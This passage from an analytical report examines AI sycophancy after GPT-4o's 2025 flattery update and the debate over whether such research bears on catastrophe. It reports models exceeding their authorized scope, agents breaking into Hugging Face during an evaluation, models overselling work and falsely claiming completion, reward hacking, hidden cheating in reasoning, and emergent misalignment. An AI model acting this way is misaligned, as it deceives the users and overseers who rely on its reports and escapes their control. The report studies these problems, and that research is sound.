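Sycophancy could also fit elsewhere in the report. The section on malfunctions covers reliability and loss of control, so it could include a model that had learned the wrong aim. The systemic risks include threats to human autonomy, which would suit Cheng and colleagues' concern that people will come to depend on machines that always take their side. Treating sycophancy as misuse suggests policing the people who misuse models, treating it as a malfunction suggests changing how developers train them, and treating it as a systemic risk suggests protecting users'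 independence.

### GPT-4o and GPT-6.1 Astra

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to treat a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch. That promise may have had its most visible test in September 2026. On 28 September, Reuters reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the company had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope.

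OpenAI had already been slowing down. In July 2026 its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company then paused certain frontier training for two weeks to strengthen its network controls, monitoring and alignment training. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Altman as saying the company had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment".

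OpenAI's response appears very different from its response in April 2025, because it held the model back before the public could use it. The decision is evidence that OpenAI will give up a planned launch over a model's behavior, at least when the behavior is serious enough.

The GPT-6.1 Astra case is much weaker evidence about flattery. The model failed internal tests, so OpenAI didn't have to overrule favourable results because of a few employees' impressions, as it would have had to with GPT-4o. Customers also dislike models that go beyond their authorized scope, and that fault had just embarrassed OpenAI publicly, whereas many customers enjoy flattery.

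Models in 2026 were also far better at hacking, so a disobedient one could do more damage, and regulators were paying closer attention. Either change could explain the decision even if the company weighed behaviour the same way as before. The Reuters account doesn't establish whether OpenAI acted under its May 2025 promise or under its separate rules for dangerous capabilities.

The promise would be hardest to keep for a model that passed the company's evaluations and did well with users in A/B tests, but struck a few experienced staff as too eager to please. Outsiders might not learn of such a case whether OpenAI held the model back or released it. Companies rarely announce products they decided not to launch, and flattery in a released model might go unnoticed unless it was as obvious as GPT-4o's.

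## 2025–2026: The dispute over whether sycophancy research counts as work on catastrophe

Developers' system cards now mention sycophancy alongside sabotage, but people who work on AI safety disagree about whether studying sycophancy helps prevent catastrophe. The answer affects which projects charitable funders should support and what researchers should work on.

Some of the disagreement is about what to call the field. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss a simple definition under which AI safety includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They find that this definition conflicts with how many researchers and organisations talk about their work. Sycophancy research clearly fits the definition, because flattery harms users. People who agree about what happened with GPT-4o still disagree about whether the research also bears on very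 large, possibly irreversible failures.

### Practising while people can check the answers

Sycophancy resembles some of the failures alignment researchers fear most, because in each case training teaches a model to exploit flaws in people's judgment. With today's chatbots, researchers usually know the right answer, so they can measure how often people's approval doesn't match the truth and test remedies. They would lose that advantage with a model that knew more than any evaluator.

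One commenter on *PSA*, a June 2026 forum post about how few people work on aligning superintelligent AI, defended this kind of practice in general terms. The commenter expected many lessons from existing systems to remain useful as AI gets stronger, including techniques for supervising models and a better understanding of how honesty and reward hacking generalise. Another participant summarised, without fully endorsing, the opposing view that researchers who want to fix current models will choose the easiest methods, which may work only because the models are weak.

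Some sycophancy research is open to that objection. Pandey's 1,000 anti-sycophancy examples worked because somebody already knew the answers to the trivia questions, and nobody could write such examples for questions that no human can answer. Other experiments are better test beds for the future problem because they deliberately make answers hard for people to check. Sharma and colleagues asked crowdworkers to judge persuasive falsehoods on unfamiliar subjects without looking anything up, and Wen and colleagues gave judges only a few minutes.

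After April 2025, people who held this view could point to a public example. One commenter on *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a blog post about the withdrawn update, saw "a classic recipe for AGI Doom" (AGI is AI that can match people at most intellectual work). In July 2026, *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* listed GPT-4o as the first of three "warning shots" from the company. The second was OpenAI's o3 model, whose written reasoning contained garbled phrases and references to "watchers". The writer suspected that OpenAI had penalised the model for reasoning openly about cheating. The third was the break-in at Hugging Face.

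A commenter there accepted the first and third examples but not the second. Before it trained o3, OpenAI already knew the danger of penalising written reasoning, and in one set of tests o3's reasoning was easier to monitor than that of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, even though Claude's reads much more clearly. The commenter thought an earlier stage of training had probably garbled o3's text by accident.

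A larger weakness of the list as evidence about sycophancy is that it doesn't show that GPT-4o's flattery and the Hugging Face break-in came from the same disposition. The agents that broke in were different models from GPT-4o, though they shared a developer and a method of rewarding whatever scores well. Evidence that one kind of cheating leads to others is also mixed. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* reports that cheating learned through reinforcement learning generalised very little, in contrast to Anthropic's November 2025 result.

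Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, described behaviour closer to Cotra's sycophant in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026). In his experience, AI systems oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't, mostly on large or difficult tasks. A model that does this gains approval for work the user can't easily check. Ronny Fernandez said the post helped him put an existing doubt into words. In his view, models' pleasant answers to moral questions are little evidence of how they behave when checking is hard, because it's easy to check whether a moral judgment sounds pleasant.

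One reader on the Redwood Research blog asked how to distinguish a model that misrepresents its work from one that can't assess it accurately. The same problem arose in Wen and colleagues' reading task, where the model had seen only a tenth of each passage. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* listed things that current AIs don't do, including strategically subverting their training and covering up mistakes. Another reader doubted that AIs don't cover up mistakes, and thought they most likely don't subvert their training because they can't. The participants could therefore agree that models oversell their work but disagree about whether any model plans to deceive.

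### One failure or two

How much GPT-4o's behaviour reveals about other failures also depends on what kind of error it was. Two participants in a forum discussion agreed that it was RLHF hacking, in which the model learned to exploit users' ratings, but they disagreed about whether a second phenomenon, emergent misalignment, is a different kind of error.

Emergent misalignment occurs when developers train a model on a narrow kind of bad output and it starts behaving badly in general. In the original experiment, models trained to write insecure code also asserted that AI should enslave humans. One participant in the dispute considered this new, whereas reward hacking had been familiar since at least 2016 and flattery was simply a version of it for chatbots. The participant argued that reward hacking couldn't explain the models' behaviour, because a standard reward model would give praise of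 enslavement a low score. The participant thought that training had instead brought out a villainous persona that the models had learned from human writing during pretraining.

The other participant saw both as unintended generalisation from a system nobody understands. On this view, the main lesson is that developers can't predict how training will generalise, and fixing each strange result separately misses it.

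If the first participant is right, research on flattery won't reveal much about villainous personas, and researchers need to study each directly. If the second is right, GPT-4o is one example from a large and unpredictable class. That makes it more relevant to catastrophe but less useful as a test bed, because a remedy for flattery might not work on the next unexpected behavior.

### Misaligned but not deadly

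In a 2025 essay, a computational physicist who considers extinction by AI extremely unlikely accepted most of the alignment researchers' premises. The physicist expects training to produce deceitful, sycophantic and lazy models, and calls such models misaligned, but thinks that rather than acting like conquerors they would behave like an office worker who looks busy and flatters the boss.

The argument starts with an imagined researcher who trains mice to solve a maze but can only measure how long the cheese takes to disappear. Some mice squeeze through weak points in the walls and reach the cheese first. The researcher keeps these mice and ends up with mice that cheat and can't solve mazes. If the researcher blocks one hole, the mice use another. Developers have limited money and computing power, so they will similarly prefer a model that looks just as good but costs less.

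The physicist thinks this pressure also works against grand ambitions. Ngo and others expect models to develop broad goals because training reinforces such goals across many tasks. But a model that wanted to cut down every tree would eventually cut down a neighbour's, and the company would correct it. A model that planned for the next ten thousand years would waste effort that a rival could spend on its current task. Taking over the world is difficult and dangerous, and a model trained to please people would have little reason to anger all of them. It would also be little help to a terrorist, because it would overpraise a weak weapon.

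One reader replied that, in experiments, weaker models have successfully supervised stronger ones, and the stronger models didn't simply copy their supervisors' mistakes. If that keeps working, developers may train away much of the laziness, and with it the protection the physicist expects. Models have also become much more capable since the essay appeared.

The Hugging Face break-in supports only part of the physicist's argument. *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* observed that the break-in was foolish for any model with long-term aims, because OpenAI was bound to discover it. This fits the physicist's prediction that models will care only about the task in front of them. But the physicist also expected such models to avoid risky ventures, and these agents attacked another company during a test.

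A researcher who studies deceptive alignment raised another doubt about sycophancy as a route to catastrophe. The researcher tentatively argued that a model would struggle to cause a catastrophe by unintentionally and systematically deceiving people who were looking for deception. A model capable of escaping notice would probably realise what it was doing, and would then either stop or continue on purpose. Someone replied that tobacco executives may sincerely believe their work is justified, because people who don't believe it rarely become tobacco executives. Training on approval could similarly select models that represent convenient falsehoods as true. Such a model wouldn't be deceptive in the strict sense, and a lie detector would miss it.

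The physicist sees a possible catastrophe if lazy, flattering models ran government departments and much of the economy, because conditions could get worse while every measure showed improvement. Cotra feared a similar disaster from sycophantic models. A reader can therefore accept the whole argument against extinction and still think that sycophancy research bears on catastrophe, as this report uses the word.

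### A fault in the incentives

In spring 2025, Jasmine Sun argued in her newsletter jasmi.news that sycophancy was an alignment problem "but not at the model level". OpenAI could make ChatGPT less obsequious, and eventually did. Sun saw the conflict as one between the company's safety aims and its product aims, and between what people want on reflection and what they reward with a thumbs-up. She compared chatbots to social media, whose companies test changes on users and keep the ones that improve their metrics. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, similarly called the episode "far from just being a training methodology problem".

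Sun used Paul Christiano's definition of alignment, under which an AI is aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. In practice, the operator is usually the developer, whose staff want different things. The April version of GPT-4o was misaligned by the standard of OpenAI's Model Spec, which told models not to dole out praise, but it did well on user retention. Whether it was aligned under Christiano's definition therefore depends on which part of the company counts as the operator.

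Her claim that OpenAI fixed the problem is open to challenge, since OpenAI had only gone back to an earlier model. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* pointed out that ChatGPT had been reinforcing some users' delusions before the update, although the update made this much worse. Cold Takes' *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* had already described the more general "Lance Armstrong problem", named after the cyclist who passed drug tests while doping. When an AI passes a safety test, its developer may have made it safe or just good at hiding its faults. OpenAI's later sycophancy tests can't fully distinguish these cases.

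Blaming incentives does not make the stakes smaller, either. Sun wrote that companies could learn to understand and steer their models and still create tremendous risk, because markets, governments and ambitious executives would decide how to use them. An AI that does exactly what its operator wants can still show a drug advert to an addict. She worried that researchers paid too much attention to misaligned models and would be surprised by harm from elsewhere. Her argument is a reason to study how companies decide what to release, as well as what goes on inside models.

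A faulty incentive can also produce a faulty model, as it did with GPT-4o. If a company trained a far more capable model under the same incentive, the company's motives would explain the bad training, but users would still have to deal with whatever the model had learned.

### Work that companies would pay for anyway

Some critics who take extinction risk very seriously object to much of the research done in its name. In a 2026 essay, one of them argues that researchers project threats imagined for superintelligent AI, such as long-term deception and self-preservation, onto today's language models. The essay is about safety research in general and doesn't mention sycophancy.

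The critic sees two confusions. The first is between an AI that pursues its own goals against people and one that merely failed to learn what its developers wanted. When researchers put a model in a contrived dilemma and it chooses to deceive, they may learn only that it can reason through the dilemma. The critic compares drawing broader conclusions from such a test to predicting that future AI will be deeply spiritual because a current model can write about universal oneness. The second confusion is between reducing existential risk and making a product safe to sell. The critic argues that companies need evaluations, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and monitoring to sell their models, so this work isn't neglected and charitable money would do more good elsewhere. Charitable funding may even do harm by speeding up the adoption of AI, just as paying to make self-driving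 cars safer would lead people to adopt them sooner.

*Stephen Fowler's Shortform* had made the last point more strongly by May 2024, a year before the GPT-4o update. Fowler asked readers to imagine that GPT-3 had been wildly misaligned. It would have been too weak to threaten humanity, but AI companies would have been less attractive to investors. He argued that alignment researchers attract investment by improving current models, and so increase existential risk. Someone replied that Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, had been wildly misaligned and people found it cute. Fowler then explained that by "aligned" he meant behaving in line with the parent company's profit motive, and that a chatbot that regularly expressed toxic opinions would be bad for business.

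Both arguments are harder to apply to sycophancy because many users like flattery, as OpenAI's A/B tests suggested. Companies have good reason to remove flattery that annoys customers but much less reason to remove flattery that keeps them coming back, so research on the second kind may well be neglected. Removing that kind of flattery could also make chatbots less profitable, the opposite of the effect Fowler fears.

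The critic's first distinction fits the evidence on sycophancy better. GPT-4o failed to learn the behavior described in the Model Spec, and the published evidence doesn't show that it had a hidden goal. The critic prefers to describe current systems as dangerous because they are messy rather than because they are powerful, which fairly describes the April update.

Fowler also compared the future of alignment to a Wallace and Gromit scene in which the dog Gromit lays railway track just in front of the moving train he is riding. He argued that companies will use each generation of AI to build the next, so researchers who only know how to align the current generation will run out of track. He concluded that the field needs a general theory of alignment.

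The comparison also suggests a direct way sycophancy could contribute to a catastrophe. Many people hope that today's models will help to align their successors. A model that tells researchers their flawed idea is sound, or oversells its own experiments, could spoil that work without scheming or its flattery developing into anything worse. One of Greenblatt's readers made a similar argument about automated alignment research, where telling real progress from reward hacking is "the whole point". To find out how serious this is, experimenters would need to test models on research proposals with known flaws, because answers to trivia questions reveal little about how a model judges research.

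### How people count the work

*PSA*, whose two writers don't work on alignment, tries to list everyone working directly on aligning superintelligent AI. It names the Alignment Research Center, some teams at Google DeepMind, a newly announced organisation called Sequent, and scattered individuals. It puts most other safety work in a separate group that includes capability evaluations, policy and work on understanding misalignment, though it allows that the last might partly count. Neither list mentions sycophancy, which would probably belong with understanding misalignment or with what *PSA* calls production alignment, meaning work to make current models behave well.

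The commenter who defended such work personally estimated that "a few hundred" people do direct alignment research. The estimate includes people who study how honesty and reward hacking generalise, so it would presumably include a good deal of sycophancy research. Another commenter would exclude anyone whose work amounts to adding instructions to a system prompt, which was OpenAI's first response to GPT-4o's flattery. Whether sycophancy work counts can therefore depend on its method.

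*The Field of AI Alignment*, a December 2024 critique, gives a reason to be suspicious of popular topics. In its example, a new researcher called Alice spends months on a hard problem, correctly realises that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for policy work. Another, Bob, chooses an easier problem, gets results he can show, and stays, although his results don't address anything that is holding the field back. The critique argues that the field fills with people like Bob over time.

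Sycophancy research has some of the features that would attract Bob, since tests are easy to run and results come quickly. Ye and colleagues counted papers and found that the literature also leans toward what is easy to measure. These features could make the topic grow even if it didn't matter much. But easy problems can matter too, so the pattern is a reason to examine each project's link to catastrophe rather than dismiss them all.

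### What a single episode can show

People who disagree about all this often cite the same episode, so it helps to ask how much the episode should change anyone's mind. Suppose someone gives a hypothesis a 30% chance before April 2025. Let a be the chance of the GPT-4o episode if the hypothesis is true, and b its chance if the hypothesis is false. Bayes' rule gives the new credence:

new credence = 0.3a / (0.3a + 0.7b)

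One hypothesis is that training on approval gives models a lasting aim of winning approval, which more capable models would pursue by deceit. The alternative is that such training produces only shallow habits. Both predict that a model trained partly on thumbs-up ratings will flatter people. If the first hypothesis gives this flattery a 95% chance and the second gives it a 90% chance, observing it would raise a 30% credence in the first to about 31%.

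Another hypothesis is that a leading company will release a model despite its own staff's unease if the user figures look good. Suppose the episode had a 60% chance of happening if this hypothesis is true and a 20% chance if it is false. A 30% credence in the hypothesis would then rise to about 56% after the episode. All these numbers are invented, and different ones lead to different conclusions.

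| Hypothesis | Chance of the episode if true | Chance if false | Credence after, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models acquire a lasting aim | 95% | 90% | 31% |
| Models acquire a lasting aim | 95% | 40% | 50% |
| Companies release despite unease | 60% | 20% | 56% |
| Companies release despite unease | 60% | 50% | 34% |

The second row suits someone who expected shallow habits to disappear during ordinary testing and was surprised that they survived. The last row suits someone who thinks even a careful company would probably have released the model, because it had no test for flattery and the staff's warnings were vague. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that employees discussed the sycophancy problem before the release, which is a reason to prefer the third row to the fourth.

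The result also depends on how many updates could have gone wrong. Suppose careless companies release a badly flattering model in 10% of updates and careful ones in 3%, and the initial probability that companies are careless is 30%. One bad update from a company chosen in advance raises that probability to 59%. But if the news would have reported a bad update from any company, and there were 20 updates, the chance of at least one bad update is 88% if the companies are careless and 46% if they are careful. A report of a bad update then raises the probability of carelessness only to 45%.

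With most plausible numbers, the episode is better evidence for Sun's argument about companies than for a claim about models' motives. So is the July 2026 list of warning shots, which mainly records one developer's decisions. To learn about motives, researchers need observations that the competing hypotheses predict differently, such as whether a model flatters less when told the user won't see its answer. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found little difference when they tried this with factual questions.

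### Who changed their mind

Several arguments in the dispute predate the episode. Fowler's claim about investment dates from May 2024 at the latest, and *The Field of AI Alignment* from December 2024. The physicist was already sceptical about extinction. The commenter who saw a recipe for doom wrote of "failing with even less dignity than expected", which suggests that the commenter was already pessimistic and took the news as confirmation. The commenter also made an argument close to the physicist's, that a strong tendency to cheat might at least stop this way of training models from producing much greater capabilities.

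Sun wrote that the GPT-4o episode made her realise she had taken the concept of AI alignment for granted, and she went on to work out a position. But she wasn't surprised that a company had released a flattering chatbot, only that other people were. Fernandez credited Greenblatt's post, not GPT-4o, with clarifying a doubt he already had. OpenAI changed how it used feedback and approved releases, but in its statements about the episode it treated sycophancy as a danger to users, not as a warning of catastrophe.

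In a forum discussion of how well Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had generalised its apparently good values, one participant argued that models had turned out better than many people predicted in 2022, and that this justified an update of about one bit toward less worry. That doubles the odds, so a 30% probability would rise to about 46%. A second participant conceded that the models' behaviour was stronger evidence against some 2022 views than they had previously allowed. A third cited GPT-4o and Sydney as intense examples of the strange generalisation that had supposedly not appeared.

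The second participant also admitted that when a view fell out of favour, it was tempting to assume one had held the surviving view all along, a habit that makes changes of mind hard to document. Written predictions help to prevent this. *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* had claimed that Anthropic's training was why its models had produced no warning shots on the scale of OpenAI's. In a note added later, the writer admitted that a prediction that Claude was better had failed, and told readers to discount the rest of the post accordingly. The retraction concerned Claude's conduct, and the writer's view of GPT-4o's sycophancy stayed in the post.
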